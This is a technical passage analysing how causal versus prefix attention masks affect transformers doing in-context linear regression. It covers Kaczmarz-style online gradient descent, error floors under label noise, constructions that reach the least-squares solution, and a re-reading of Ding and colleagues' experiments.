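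A single identity is enough for most of what follows. Let $\mathbf e_j=\mathbf w_j^*-\mathbf w$ be the error of the *j*th fixed point, and let each label be $\mathbf w\mathbf x$ plus noise ε. The Kaczmarz step deletes the part of the error that lies along the new input and puts the label's noise in its place. The rest of the error is at right angles to the input and stays as it was. By Pythagoras,

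$$\|\mathbf e_{j+1}\|^2=\|\mathbf e_j\|^2-\frac{(\mathbf e_j\mathbf x_{j+1})^2}{\|\mathbf x_{j+1}\|^2}+\frac{\varepsilon_{j+1}^2}{\|\mathbf x_{j+1}\|^2}.$$

### Noisy labels

Suppose every input is the number 1, so that the labels are repeated noisy measurements of one quantity. Least squares returns their mean, whose error variance is σ²/*n* if each label has noise variance σ². The Kaczmarz step fits the newest label exactly and so discards the earlier ones. The causal fixed point is therefore the last label, whose error variance is σ² regardless of the number of examples in the prompt.

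In this case a shallow causal stack does better than a deep one. With the labels 1 and 3 and η = 1, both stacks return the mean, 2, after one layer. The prefix stack stays at 2, while the causal stack moves to 2.75, then 3, then 3.06, and converges to 3.

With more dimensions, each step overwrites the error along only one direction, and older examples fade gradually. Suppose all inputs have the same length. In the long run, the expected squared length of the error stops changing, so the last two terms of the identity must cancel on average, which makes the average of $(\mathbf e_j\mathbf x_{j+1})^2$ equal to σ². Since $\mathbf e_j\mathbf x_{j+1}$ is the error in predicting a fresh input from the first *j* examples, the excess error (the error on a new query beyond what label noise makes unavoidable) settles at σ². Measured against noisy query labels, the causal stack then has twice the lowest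 possible error. This limit does not depend on how the directions of the inputs are distributed.

The speed of the approach does depend on it. For inputs uniform on a sphere, a random direction contains a share 1/*d* of the squared error on average, and the excess error after *n* examples is

$$E_n=\sigma^2+\Bigl(1-\frac1d\Bigr)^n\,(E_0-\sigma^2),$$

where $E_0$ is the error from always predicting zero. If the noise variance is larger than $E_0$, the examples do harm: the prediction gets worse as the prompt grows, and a model that ignored the examples would be more accurate.

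Least squares averages out the noise, leaving an excess error of roughly σ²*d*/*n* for long prompts, or exactly σ²*d*/(*n* − *d* − 1) with Gaussian inputs. In 16 dimensions that gives 0.70σ² for 40 examples and 0.04σ² for 400, while the causal stack stays near σ². Least squares can do worse than the causal stack on short prompts. With 18 examples the formula gives 16σ², because 16 weights fitted to 18 noisy labels follow the noise closely, and the error only falls below σ² beyond 33 examples. Ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty would be better than either.

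For a general step μ, the same balance gives an excess error of

$$\frac{\mu\,\sigma^2}{2-\mu},$$

and on a sphere the error approaches this value by a factor of 1 − μ(2 − μ)/*d* per example. With μ = 0.1 in 16 dimensions the floor drops to about 0.05σ², but the factor is only 1 − 1/84 instead of 1 − 1/16. A filter designer can choose between speed and accuracy. The constructed stack offers no such choice, because its fixed points correspond to μ = 1 whatever η is. That is the fastest setting for noiseless labels.

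Inputs of varying length raise the error floor, because a short input turns a given label error into a large change in the weights. For Gaussian inputs, the floor is σ²*d*/(*d* − 2), or 1.14σ² in 16 dimensions. *Mean-square Analysis of the NLMS Algorithm* (2021) gives formulas for more general inputs. In these too, the long-run weight error is proportional to the noise variance when the step is constant.

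### The convergence horizon in numerical analysis

Numerical analysts reached a similar conclusion about solving equations with errors on the right-hand side. Needell (2009), in *Randomized Kaczmarz solver for noisy linear systems*, proved that the randomised method approaches the true solution at the noiseless rate until it is about √*R* · γ away, where γ is the largest label error relative to the length of its input. Her proof uses the identity above, with the largest noise term instead of the average. *A Note on Randomized Kaczmarz Algorithm for Solving Doubly-Noisy Linear Systems* (2023) calls this remaining distance the convergence horizon. *On Convergence Behavior of Randomized Kaczmarz-type Methods* (2026) restates that label noise leaves the rate unchanged and that the horizon depends on the noise and the conditioning of the matrix.

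A horizon does not by itself make the method worse than least squares. Needell shows that her bound is sharp using a system in which the matrix is the identity, the true solution is zero and every label is wrong by 1. The method converges to the vector of ones, at distance √*d* from the truth. But the least-squares solution is also the vector of ones, because there is only one equation per unknown and so nothing to average. The method is less accurate than least squares only when there are many more examples than dimensions, because more examples then make least squares steadily more accurate but don't shrink the horizon.

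Upper bounds on the horizon can also be loose when the inputs are uneven. Wang, Agaskar and Lu (2015), in *Randomized Kaczmarz Algorithm for Inconsistent Linear Systems*, derived the exact mean squared error and found in simulations that the earlier bounds can be several orders of magnitude too high. Those bounds assume that the error always lies in the direction where the method makes the least progress. When the method progresses equally in every direction, as it does for inputs spread evenly over a sphere, this assumption doesn't loosen the bounds. In Needell's simulations, which used well-conditioned matrices such as 2000 × 100 Gaussian ones, the error came out close to her threshold.

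### Smaller steps and labels that no linear function fits

The fixed points are right on average even with noise. For inputs on a sphere, the mean of the error vector shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/*d* per example and tends to zero. The estimates still scatter around the true weights, and a smaller step reduces this scatter. *Knowledge-Aided Kaczmarz and LMS Algorithms* (2017) uses the full step width at first and then reduces it linearly to zero, and *A Novel Variable Step Size NLMS Algorithm* (2015) ties the step to an estimate of the noise power.

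When every input is 1, a decreasing step of 1/*j* on the *j*th label produces the running mean, which is the least-squares solution. For inputs on a sphere, a step of μ = *d*/*j* (once *j* exceeds *d*) reduces the excess error to about σ²*d*/*n*, the same leading term as for least squares. One pass over the examples in order is therefore enough to get close to the least-squares solution if the step shrinks, and the failure to converge comes from keeping the step constant.

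A floor can also occur without noise, because ε in the identity can be any part of the label that the best linear function misses, even a fixed function of the input. Suppose the inputs are uniform on a sphere, every label contains a constant offset *b*, and the model has no intercept. The best linear predictor is then wrong by *b* on every query. Least squares approaches that predictor as the prompt grows. The causal stack corrects the full offset at every step, each time along a different direction, and its excess error settles at *b*², so its total error is twice that of the best linear predictor.

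### Noiseless labels

Without noise, the last term of the identity disappears and the error can only shrink. For evenly spread inputs, Strohmer and Vershynin's bound becomes an equality, and the expected squared error after *n* examples is (1 − 1/*d*)ⁿ times its initial value.

Least squares needs far fewer examples, since *d* independent inputs determine the weights. In 16 dimensions, it is exact after 16 examples, while the causal fixed point still has 36% of its initial squared error. The difference is smaller in very short prompts. After eight examples, the least-squares solution with the shortest weight vector still has 50% of the initial squared error, and the causal fixed point has 60%.

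These rates affect how to read the main argument of Ding and colleagues. They cite a result that online gradient descent reaches the optimum only if its step decays with the number of examples, observe that the Kaczmarz step does not decay, and conclude that a causal model may never reach the least-squares solution, however many examples it has. But the step needs to decay only when the best weights still leave errors on individual labels. Each new label then pushes the weights away from the optimum, and they settle only if the step shrinks. With noiseless linear labels, the errors at the solution are zero, so the corrections are too, and the step size can stay constant.

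For prompts of limited length, they go further and write that a causal model cannot reach the optimum. This is true of random inputs, for which a finite number of steps almost never lands exactly on the solution. It is false when the inputs are orthogonal, because each Kaczmarz step then preserves the fit to earlier examples, and *d* steps give the exact weights.

### The constructed model with up to 300 examples

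Ding and colleagues tested the constructed model only on noiseless linear labels. The weights were standard Gaussian, and each input had 16 entries, each uniform between −1 and 1. On 40-example prompts, the causal query error stayed above 0.1. They also computed the query error at the fixed points for prompts of up to 300 examples, and it fell below 0.01 only with more than 100 examples.

The noiseless rate accounts for both numbers. Inputs of this kind favour no direction on average, so the factor per example is 15/16, and the expected query error at the fixed point is

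$$\frac{16}{3}\Bigl(\frac{15}{16}\Bigr)^n .$$

This equals 0.40 at 40 examples and first drops below 0.01 at 98. The error remaining at the 40-example plateau is therefore due to the short prompt and would keep falling with more examples. Ding and colleagues say the same of this curve, writing that the causal model does "eventually converge to optimal solution" if the inputs have mean zero.

They then added a constant of 1, 2 or 3 to every entry of every input, and convergence got worse as the constant grew. The shift makes all the inputs point in nearly the same direction. At a mean of 3, only about 3% of an input's squared length lies outside that shared direction, and that small part has to determine 15 of the 16 weights. For an input mean of *m*, *R* is 16 + 48*m*². The table gives the resulting limits on the squared weight error, as a share of its initial value.

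| Input mean | *R* | Factor per example | Error left after 40 examples, at most | Error left after 300 examples, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1 − 1/16 | 8% | below 0.001% |
| 1 | 64 | 1 − 1/64 | 53% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 208 | 1 − 1/208 | 82% | 24% |
| 3 | 448 | 1 − 1/448 | 91% | 51% |

The factors are approximate because Strohmer and Vershynin choose long inputs more often, whereas the examples in a prompt are drawn without that preference. For the shifted inputs, the factors also understate the speed of decay, which is up to about twice as fast. This is because a step that corrects some of the error outside the shared direction moves part of it into the shared direction, and the next example removes nearly all of that part. Even at the faster rate, around a quarter of the squared weight error would remain after 300 examples at mean 3.

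Ding and colleagues present the shifted inputs as further evidence that a causal model is not optimal for few-shot learning. This is fair as a claim about the number of examples, since least squares still needs only 16 at any mean. But the shift also means that the prefix stack needs more layers to converge. At mean 3, the average of $\mathbf x\mathbf x^\top$ has eigenvalues of 1/3 and about 144, a ratio of 433. With many examples and the best step size, plain gradient descent needs about 1,000 layers to reduce the weight error a hundredfold. Comparing causal fixed points with the exact least-squares solution does not account for these extra layers.

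None of these tests makes the causal model fail to converge. At means 1 to 3, Strohmer and Vershynin's theorem still guarantees convergence, but at a slower rate. The failure that Ding and colleagues infer from the constant step would appear only with label noise or with labels that are not linear in the inputs. With a noise variance of 0.1, for instance, the curve for mean zero would have flattened out slightly above 0.1, while least squares would have fallen below 0.01 well before 300 examples.

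### Sequences in which each input determines the next

The examples in text and time series are not independent, so random draws are only a convenient assumption. Sander and Peyré (2024) studied the same kind of causal update in *Towards Understanding the Universality of Transformers for Next-Token Prediction*, using sequences in which each vector is a fixed function of the one before, $\mathbf x_{t+1}=f(\mathbf x_t)$. The function *f* changes from sequence to sequence, so the model has to infer it from the context. Each consecutive pair is an in-context example, with $\mathbf x_t$ as the input and $\mathbf x_{t+1}$ as the label.

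Causal kernel descent starts from full-batch gradient descent and cuts the sum at each position to include only past and current vectors. It allows a kernel, a similarity score $k(\mathbf x_t,\mathbf x_s)$, in place of the inner product. With the exponential of the inner product as the kernel, it covers softmax attention. At the fixed point, a weighted sum at each position is zero, so dividing that sum by the softmax normaliser does not change the fixed point.

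In their layout, a position makes its prediction before its own label has arrived. At the fixed point it therefore holds the prediction that the earlier pairs imply for the next vector. Let **W** be the true map and $\mathbf W_t$ the estimate from the first *t* pairs. The error is a product of projections:

$$\mathbf W_t-\mathbf W=-\mathbf W\,\mathbf P_1\mathbf P_2\cdots\mathbf P_t ,$$

where $\mathbf P_s$ removes the component along the *s*th input (or along its image in the kernel's feature space). This is the Kaczmarz update again, in a form that makes no assumption about randomness. Whether the estimate converges depends on whether the projections together remove everything.

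Sander and Peyré prove that the next-vector error tends to zero in three cases:

- If *f* is an orthogonal map, meaning a rotation or reflection, and attention is linear, the error vanishes for every map and starting vector. For almost all of them, $\mathbf W_t$ also converges to **W** exponentially fast. The exceptions include sequences that never enter some direction, about which no method could learn anything.
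- If *f* is orthogonal and the kernel is exponential, the error still vanishes, but the theorem gives no rate. The proof uses a characterisation by Kwapień and Mycielski of the stationary sequences on which the Kaczmarz method works in infinite-dimensional spaces.
- If the sequence is periodic and the kernel is exponential, the error vanishes exponentially fast, because one full period of projections shrinks every remaining error by at least a fixed factor.

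In numerical tests averaged over five sequences, the errors fell as the theorems predict. They also fell for a non-linear rotation in four dimensions, a case that has no proof.

These results show that a causal model with closely related weights is accurate in the limit, which is compatible with Ding and colleagues' findings because the data and the question are different. Here all the sequences are noiseless, and the theorems are mainly about predicting the next vector of the same sequence. The identity for the Kaczmarz step is enough to guarantee success at that task. Without noise, every step reduces the squared weight error by the squared prediction error divided by the squared length of the input. The weight error starts out finite, so the prediction errors on inputs of bounded length must tend to zero, whatever the order of the inputs. Sander and Peyré's theorems also establish the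 convergence of the weights and the exponential rates.

Sander and Peyré state that, without further assumptions, the error is not guaranteed to vanish for an arbitrary input, such as a query that does not continue the sequence. For example, take two-dimensional inputs of length 1, each turned slightly from the last, by 1 radian, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on. The turns add up to infinity, so the inputs keep circling. After each step, the remaining error is at right angles to the newest input, and the next turn multiplies its length by the cosine of the angle. The product of all these cosines is about 0.39, so the error does not shrink to zero.

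The weight error therefore never falls below 39% of the length it had after the first example, and it rotates with the inputs. Predictions for the next input become more and more accurate because that input is almost at right angles to the error, but a query in the direction of the error gets a wrong answer at any prompt length. Least squares finds the exact weights after two examples. So even with noiseless labels, unlimited examples and inputs in every direction, the causal fixed points need not converge to the least-squares solution. This failure does not occur with random inputs, because the angles between successive inputs do not keep shrinking.

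Sander and Peyré list the absence of noise as a limitation and leave noisy sequences to future work. *Stability of the Kaczmarz Reconstruction for Stationary Sequences* (2019) studies the effect of an additive error in each measurement for stationary sequences, the type that Sander and Peyré's second theorem relies on. The plain method also needs a modification in this setting, and stability comes from the limiting behaviour of an added relaxation parameter. This parameter plays a role similar to that of the shrinking step in an adaptive filter.

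## Whether a causal transformer is confined to online gradient descent

A causal transformer is not confined to online gradient descent, at least in its answer to the query. With different weights, a multilayer causal transformer can follow full-batch gradient descent exactly and approach the least-squares solution, even when the labels are noisy.

This is consistent with the propositions of Ding and colleagues, who prove that the residual weights lead to online gradient descent under a causal mask. They do not prove that a causal transformer can do no better, which would require a result covering every possible choice of weights. At the end of their derivation, they acknowledge that the update rules hold only for their structured linear model, a qualification missing from the paper's title. They add that they believe the difference between the masks extends to transformers in general, because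 it comes from the architecture.

A limit that holds for one setting of the matrices **K**, **Q**, **V** and **P** is a limit of those weights. It is a limit of the architecture only if it holds for every setting, so one counterexample is enough to refute the architectural claim.

### Iterating on the query

Under a causal mask, the residual construction takes a correct gradient step only in the first layer, where the examples are still unmodified. The counterexample leaves the examples unmodified in every layer and updates only the query's vector.

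Give the query an extra vector **v**, which starts as $\mathbf x_{query}$. In each layer the query compares **v** with every example input and subtracts a multiple of that input:

$$\mathbf v\leftarrow\mathbf v-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf x_i\,(\mathbf x_i^\top\mathbf v).$$

Write $\mathbf v^{(0)},\mathbf v^{(1)},\dots$ for the successive values, and let the query add them up in a second vector, $\mathbf u^{(l)}=\mathbf v^{(0)}+\dots+\mathbf v^{(l-1)}$. A last layer compares **u** with the inputs and collects the labels:

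$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,(\mathbf x_i^\top\mathbf u^{(l)}).$$

This is the prediction of full-batch gradient descent after *l* steps. To see why, let $\mathbf A=\frac{\eta}{n}\mathbf X\mathbf X^\top$. Each layer multiplies **v** by **I** − **A**, so $\mathbf v^{(k)}=(\mathbf I-\mathbf A)^k\mathbf x_{query}$. The full-batch update is $\mathbf w^{(l)}=\mathbf w^{(l-1)}(\mathbf I-\mathbf A)+\frac{\eta}{n}\mathbf y\mathbf X^\top$, and unrolling it from zero gives

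$$\mathbf w^{(l)}=\frac{\eta}{n}\,\mathbf y\mathbf X^\top\bigl[\mathbf I+(\mathbf I-\mathbf A)+\dots+(\mathbf I-\mathbf A)^{l-1}\bigr].$$

Multiplying the bracket by $\mathbf x_{query}$ gives exactly $\mathbf u^{(l)}$. Hence $\hat y=\mathbf w^{(l)}\mathbf x_{query}$, for every prompt and at every depth.

The numbers below are for the three-example prompt used earlier, with η/n = 1/2 and the query (1, 0), whose correct label is 1.

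| Steps *l* | Newest **v** | Sum **u** | Prediction | Causal residual stack after *l* layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, −0.5) | (1, −0.5) | 0.75 | 2 |
| 3 | (0.25, 0) | (1.25, −0.5) | 1.25 | 2 |
| Limit | (0, 0) | (1.33, −0.67) | 1 | 2 |

The predictions 2, 0.75 and 1.25 are those of the prefix stack. The causal mask doesn't affect them, because the query attends to all the examples under either mask and reads only their original inputs and labels. The order of the examples doesn't matter either, since every layer sums over all of them. With noisy labels, the prediction still approaches the least-squares prediction, without the error floor of the Kaczmarz update.

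The causal mask damages the residual construction but not the other one, although both run the same algorithm and compute products of the form $\mathbf y\mathbf X^\top(\mathbf I-\mathbf A)^k\mathbf x_{query}$. The residual construction starts with the labels and passes corrections from example to example, which requires the full table of inner products that the mask cuts down to **T**. The other construction starts with the query, so no information has to pass between examples.

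### What the construction costs

The vectors **v** and **u** need 2*d* entries beyond the *d* + 1 that hold an input and its label. Adding **v** to **u** happens within one position, so the feed-forward part of an ordinary transformer block can do it. The read-out needs one more layer, so *l* steps take *l* + 1 layers if **u** starts empty.

One can save both **u** and the extra layer by collecting the labels along the way. The same attention scores that update **v** can also update a running prediction *p*:

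$$p\leftarrow p+\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,(\mathbf x_i^\top\mathbf v).$$

Here each example enters as $(\mathbf x_i,y_i,\mathbf 0)$ and the query as $(\mathbf 0,0,\mathbf x_{query})$, and *p* accumulates in the query's label slot. One linear head is enough, with the same matrices in every layer. Each position has 2*d* + 1 entries, and *l* steps take *l* layers. The examples don't change from layer to layer because their own **v** is zero. The query's connection to itself has no effect because the part of its vector that serves as the key is zero.

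The counterexample doesn't settle whether a causal stack with only *d* + 1 entries per position could do as well. This matters little in practice, because transformers are rarely so narrow. For inputs with 16 entries, the construction needs 33 entries per position, and the softmax transformers that Ding and colleagues trained on such inputs had 128.

### The published version for sequences

Von Oswald and colleagues published a construction of this kind in their paper on mesa-optimization, as the unbiased alternative to stacking their one-step layer. Their data are sequences in which the model predicts each observation from the one before, so every position has a query of its own, the current observation $\mathbf s_t$. The best prediction (with a small ridge penalty) requires the solution **z** of a linear system,

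$$\Bigl(\mathbf S_{t-1}\mathbf S_{t-1}^\top+\tfrac1\lambda\mathbf I\Bigr)\mathbf z=\mathbf s_t ,$$

where the columns of $\mathbf S_{t-1}$ are the earlier observations and 1/λ is the strength of the penalty. With **M** for the matrix on the left, the solution is the infinite sum $\mathbf s_t+(\mathbf I-\mathbf M)\mathbf s_t+(\mathbf I-\mathbf M)^2\mathbf s_t+\dots$, provided that the eigenvalues of **M** lie between 0 and 2. Each causal linear attention layer supplies one more term, at all positions in parallel. A final layer then takes a single gradient step with **z** in place of $\mathbf s_t$, which gives the ridge solution. The vector **z** plays the part of **u**.

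(The recursion printed in the proof leaves out $\mathbf s_t$, which the method has to add back at every step. Without that term it does not approach the solution.)

They also let the step size vary from layer to layer and add a momentum term, which turns the method into Chebyshev iteration and greatly reduces the depth needed. If the largest eigenvalue of the system is 20 times the smallest, plain gradient descent with the best constant step needs about 46 steps to reduce the error a hundredfold, while Chebyshev iteration needs about 12.

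A single causal stack solves a separate system at each position, so it gives the regularized least-squares prediction for every prefix at once. A model trained on all positions, as language models are, can therefore use the construction throughout the prompt, not just at the end.

### A full weight vector at each position

Another way to avoid the restriction to online gradient descent stays closer to the analysis by Ding and colleagues. Their weight vector $\mathbf w_j$ appears only in the proof, while position *j* stores a single number, the error on its own label.

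If the position stores all *d* entries of $\mathbf w_j$ instead, it can compute the errors that these weights make on every example it sees:

$$\mathbf w_j\leftarrow\mathbf w_j+\frac{\eta}{j}\sum_{i\le j}\bigl(y_i-\mathbf w_j\mathbf x_i\bigr)\mathbf x_i^\top .$$

Apart from the division by *j*, which the version in their appendix shares, the only change is that the weight vector inside the sum is now $\mathbf w_j$ instead of $\mathbf w_i$. The update is full-batch gradient descent on the first *j* examples. One linear attention head can compute it with key $(\mathbf x_i,y_i)$, query $(-\mathbf w_j,1)$ and value $\mathbf x_i$, since the inner product of the key and query is the error. In the three-example prompt, position 2 then approaches (1, 2), already the true weight vector, whereas the residual construction takes it to (2, 1).

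*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses this design, storing the current weights in spare entries at each position. Its attention replaces the softmax with a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, and divides by the number of positions. The paper proves that *L* + 1 layers can approximate *L* steps of gradient descent for a broad class of convex losses. The last layer multiplies the stored weights by the query input.

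For least squares and ridge regression they also bound the depth. Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbf X\mathbf X^\top/n$, after adding the ridge penalty to both, and let $B$ be twice the largest prediction that their assumptions allow. A prediction error of at most ε then takes

$$\bigl\lceil 2\kappa\log(B/2\varepsilon)\bigr\rceil+1$$

layers, with up to three heads each. For κ = 20 and an error of one hundredth of the largest prediction, that is 186 layers. The bound is generous, as the figure of 46 steps for the same ratio shows, but even 46 layers is a lot for a 16-dimensional regression. Neither way around the mask removes the cost of running gradient descent in depth.

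Bai and colleagues state these theorems for full attention and treat causal transformers in an appendix, where inputs and labels occupy alternating positions, as in the experiments of Garg and colleagues. They prove that two causal layers with three heads each can copy every input into the position of its label, so that each pair again shares a position. For gradient descent, they give a short argument instead of a separate theorem. In it, the last position stores the iterates in its scratch pad, and with a small change to the division, every input position runs gradient descent on the examples before it.

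The argument is sound because each position needs only its own weights and the original examples. Dividing by 2*j* instead of the causal layer's usual 2*j* + 1 is a minor change. An input position with *j* complete examples before it has 2*j* earlier positions, so dividing by 2*j* averages over the examples, up to a factor of 2 that the step size can absorb. Dividing by 2*j* + 1 would make the effective step depend slightly on *j*, which would affect the speed of convergence but not the solution.

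Storing **w** and iterating on **v** take about the same space when each label is a single number. When each label is a vector with *d* entries, as in the sequences of von Oswald and colleagues, the weights form a matrix with *d*² entries, while **v** still has only *d*. But stored weights also work for losses other than the squared loss, and Bai and colleagues use them for logistic regression, among other methods. Iterating on the query requires the squared loss, because only that loss makes each gradient step a linear function of the weights, which allows one to rearrange the product and start from the query.

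### The case for the residual construction

Ding and colleagues studied the residual construction because it needs only one head and one layer per gradient step and adds no entries to the examples. An earlier construction by Akyürek and colleagues (2022) needed eight layers with four heads to imitate a single step. Trained transformers with two or five layers do much better on linear regression than a single step, so that construction uses too many layers per step to describe them.

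Compactness is a sensible criterion, but the residual weights are barely more compact than the alternative, which keeps a running prediction. Both use one head and one layer per step, and the alternative needs *d* more entries. Under a causal mask, the alternative also reaches a better answer at the same depth, once there are enough layers.

They also argue that training finds the residual weights, citing a 2023 paper by Zhang, Frei and Bartlett that analyses gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps. The introduction to the paper by Ding and colleagues discusses a one-layer transformer, then describes the result as convergence to "such a construction". Sander and Peyré likewise list it among the guarantees that a trained one-layer linear transformer takes one step of gradient descent, possibly preconditioned.

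So the theorem does not cover a stack, and a single layer cannot decide the question. After one layer, the residual weights and the iteration on the query give the same prediction,

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\,\mathbf x_i^\top\mathbf x_{query},$$

apart from the sign, which the residual construction flips at the end. Evidence that training finds this layer supports both equally. They differ only from the second layer on.

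The counterexample has the same weakness, because it shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) warns that its one-layer construction relies on simplifying assumptions that fail in practical transformers, and that the construction does not explain how they learn in context. In 2026, Hagiwara still considered it unclear whether training produces the regression solvers that theorists build by hand.

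Training rewards a lower loss on the query whatever the mask, so even under a causal mask the objective does not favor weights that only reach the online solution. Whether the optimizer finds better weights in a transformer of realistic depth is an empirical question.

### What the mask does prevent

Causal masking imposes some restrictions that hold for any weights. The basic one is that the output at each position depends only on that position and the ones before it, which *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (2026) derives by induction over the layers. An early example's vector therefore contains no information about later examples, however deep the network is.

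Causal masking is most restrictive at the first position. The first token can attend only to itself, so its softmax attention weight is always one and its update is the same linear map for every prompt. *Universal interpolation for deep residual self-attention networks* (2026) shows that if the first token of one prompt is the sum of the first tokens of two others, the same relation holds at every depth of an attention-only network. If the desired outputs violate that relation, no choice of weights can match them all. Otherwise, causal attention can still fit a finite batch of target sequences exactly, under certain conditions.

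That theorem concerns complete output sequences, including the output at the first position, so it does not rule out a correct answer at the query. It also concerns fitting a given batch, which is weaker than finding a rule that works on new prompts.

In linear regression, these restrictions don't harm the prediction for the query, since the examples can stay raw. Even a construction that alters the examples can work with a causal mask. Hagiwara's model, which has no causal mask, fits a straight line to one-dimensional inputs by subtracting the means in its first layer and computing the slope in its second. With a mask, the first layer instead subtracts a running mean from each example, because the layer normalization divides by the number of examples seen so far. For the inputs 0, 1 and 2 with the labels 0, 1 and 5, the masked model computes a slope of 2.6, compared with 2.5 for least squares.

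The discrepancy doesn't matter in long prompts, because with random inputs the running means converge and the slope approaches the correct one, even when the labels are noisy. If the labels have no noise, the slope is exact as soon as two inputs differ. The early examples are biased here too, but with these weights their bias doesn't prevent convergence.

The mask limits the transformer more when the query cannot hold all the intermediate results, as in kernel regression. Replacing the inner product with a kernel amounts to linear regression on a longer list of features. Under a prefix mask, the residual construction still needs only one number per example if the attention scores equal the kernel.

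Iterating on the query, however, requires a **v** with one entry per feature, which means 136 entries for the kernel $(\mathbf x_i^\top\mathbf x_j)^2$ with 16-dimensional inputs and infinitely many for the exponential kernel. The query could instead store one coefficient per example, but then its vector would grow with the prompt. This would also require the similarity of every pair of examples, while the query's attention scores only compare the query with each example.

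A prefix mask avoids this by spreading the intermediate results over the *n* example positions, which the iteration on the query does not use. This is some evidence that the difference between the masks extends beyond linear attention, although a limited number of features may approximate the kernel well enough for a particular task.

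## Trained transformers on regression under each mask

Transformers trained on linear regression with a causal mask predict more accurately than online gradient descent would. However, Ding and colleagues found that with 40 examples in the prompt, the causal models' squared error was 6 to 22 times that of transformers trained with a prefix mask, depending on the details of training. Other groups have trained causal transformers that come close to least squares.

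### The two masks on three synthetic tasks

Ding and colleagues trained ordinary softmax transformers with 24 layers, two heads per layer and 128 entries per position. They drew the 16-dimensional inputs and the weight vectors as in their tests of the constructed model. In linear regression the label is **wx**, and in sigmoid regression it is **wx** passed through the sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. In classification, each prompt has three weight vectors, and the label identifies the one that gives the input the highest score.

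The models trained for 100 epochs on 64,000 sequences and were tested on 64 new ones. Each sequence had 40 in-context examples followed by 20 queries that did not attend to one another. One version shared a single set of weights across all 24 layers, as the constructed stack does, and the other had separate weights for each layer.

| Layers | Mask | Linear regression, squared error | Sigmoid regression, squared error | Classification, % wrong |
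|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Prefix | 0.0086 | 0.00015 | 24.1 |
| Shared | Causal | 0.19 | 0.0027 | 27.0 |
| Unshared | Prefix | 0.0025 | 0.00009 | 27.6 |
| Unshared | Causal | 0.016 | 0.0029 | 32.1 |

In linear regression, even the least accurate model has 96% less error than always predicting zero. The prefix mask did better in every comparison. The differences are large in regression but only three to five points in classification. If the test sequences had 20 queries like the training ones, each classification score has a standard error of at least 1.2 points. The paper doesn't report how much the results vary across repeated training runs.

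Ding and colleagues also read out a prediction after every layer of the shared-weight models. The causal model's error fell about as fast as the prefix model's in the early layers but much more slowly in the later ones. They suggest that the causal model was approaching a worse fixed point, as the constructed stack does. But a full-batch solver would also slow down once it had only the directions in which the inputs vary little left to fit.

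### Trained causal models and the online solution

If the trained causal models followed online gradient descent, their errors would match those of the causal fixed points. With noiseless labels, the fixed points' errors are easy to calculate because each example removes 1/16 of the expected squared error. Ding and colleagues do not compare the two, but they also tested their models on prompts with 16, 24 and 32 examples, so the comparison is possible at four prompt lengths. The table gives squared errors in linear regression, and the least-squares error would be zero in every row.

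| Examples | Online gradient descent (calculated) | Causal, shared layers | Causal, unshared | Prefix, shared layers | Prefix, unshared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.90 | 1.76 | 1.12 | 1.01 | 0.97 |
| 24 | 1.13 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 32 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.040 | 0.024 | 0.0095 |
| 40 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.016 | 0.0086 | 0.0025 |

The unshared causal model does not implement the theorem's online algorithm. With 40 examples, its error is 1/25 that of online gradient descent. A different constant step size would not close this gap, because the Kaczmarz step is already the fastest one for noiseless labels. The model's error also falls much faster as the prompt gets longer. Going from 16 to 24 examples cuts its error by 88%, compared with 40% for online gradient descent.

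The causal model with shared layers stays closer to the online solution. With 16 examples the two agree within sampling error, and with 40 the model's error is about half that of the online solution. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large in an average over 64 random prompts, so this model also does slightly better than the online solution.

None of the four models solves the regression exactly. With 16 examples, even the prefix models leave almost a fifth of the initial error. Sixteen random inputs usually barely cover some direction, and an iterative method is slow to fit that direction. The models had also never trained on such short prompts.

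Ding and colleagues tested shorter prompts because they thought these might favour the causal models, in which each position attends to a different number of examples during training. This advantage cannot be large in their set-up, because all 20 queries come after all 40 examples, so neither kind of model is trained to predict from fewer. The prefix models performed better at every length in all three tasks, but the difference was smaller for short prompts. For the models with unshared layers, the ratio of causal to prefix error in linear regression rises from 1.2 at 16 examples to 6.4 at 40. The smallest gap in classification is half a point, at 16 examples with shared layers.

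On classification, the models seem to have adapted to the training length. The prefix models' error falls by about one point between 24 and 32 examples and then by more than eight between 32 and 40.

### An extra penalty, reordering and the amount of training data

Some of these models had an additional term in their training loss, which penalised non-zero outputs at the example positions. Ding and colleagues took the idea from the residual construction, where the outputs at the examples approach zero. Their main results use the penalty for shared layers and omit it for unshared ones. An appendix gives all the combinations, here for linear regression:

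| Layers | Penalty | Prefix | Causal | Causal error divided by prefix error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Yes | 0.0086 | 0.19 | 22 |
| Shared | No | 0.0067 | 0.050 | 7.5 |
| Unshared | Yes | 0.0076 | 0.044 | 5.8 |
| Unshared | No | 0.0025 | 0.016 | 6.4 |

Much of the factor of 22 therefore comes from the penalty. Without it, the causal error with shared layers falls from 0.19 to 0.05, while the prefix error hardly changes. The other three settings all give a factor of about 6 to 7.

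The penalty may harm the causal model by pushing it towards the online solution, because it rewards each position for fitting its own label, which is what happens at the causal fixed points. The model with shared layers and the penalty also has the error nearest to the online value, but this explanation is only a guess. In classification, the penalty reduced the same causal model's error from 30.5% to 27.0%.

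Another control shuffled the in-context examples during training. With unshared layers, the causal model's classification error fell from 32.1% to 26.2%, almost the same as the prefix model's 26.1%. Its regression errors also fell, from 0.016 to 0.011 in the linear task and from 0.0029 to 0.0018 in the sigmoid task, but were still 4 and 19 times as high as the prefix model's, respectively. With shared layers, shuffling had almost no effect.

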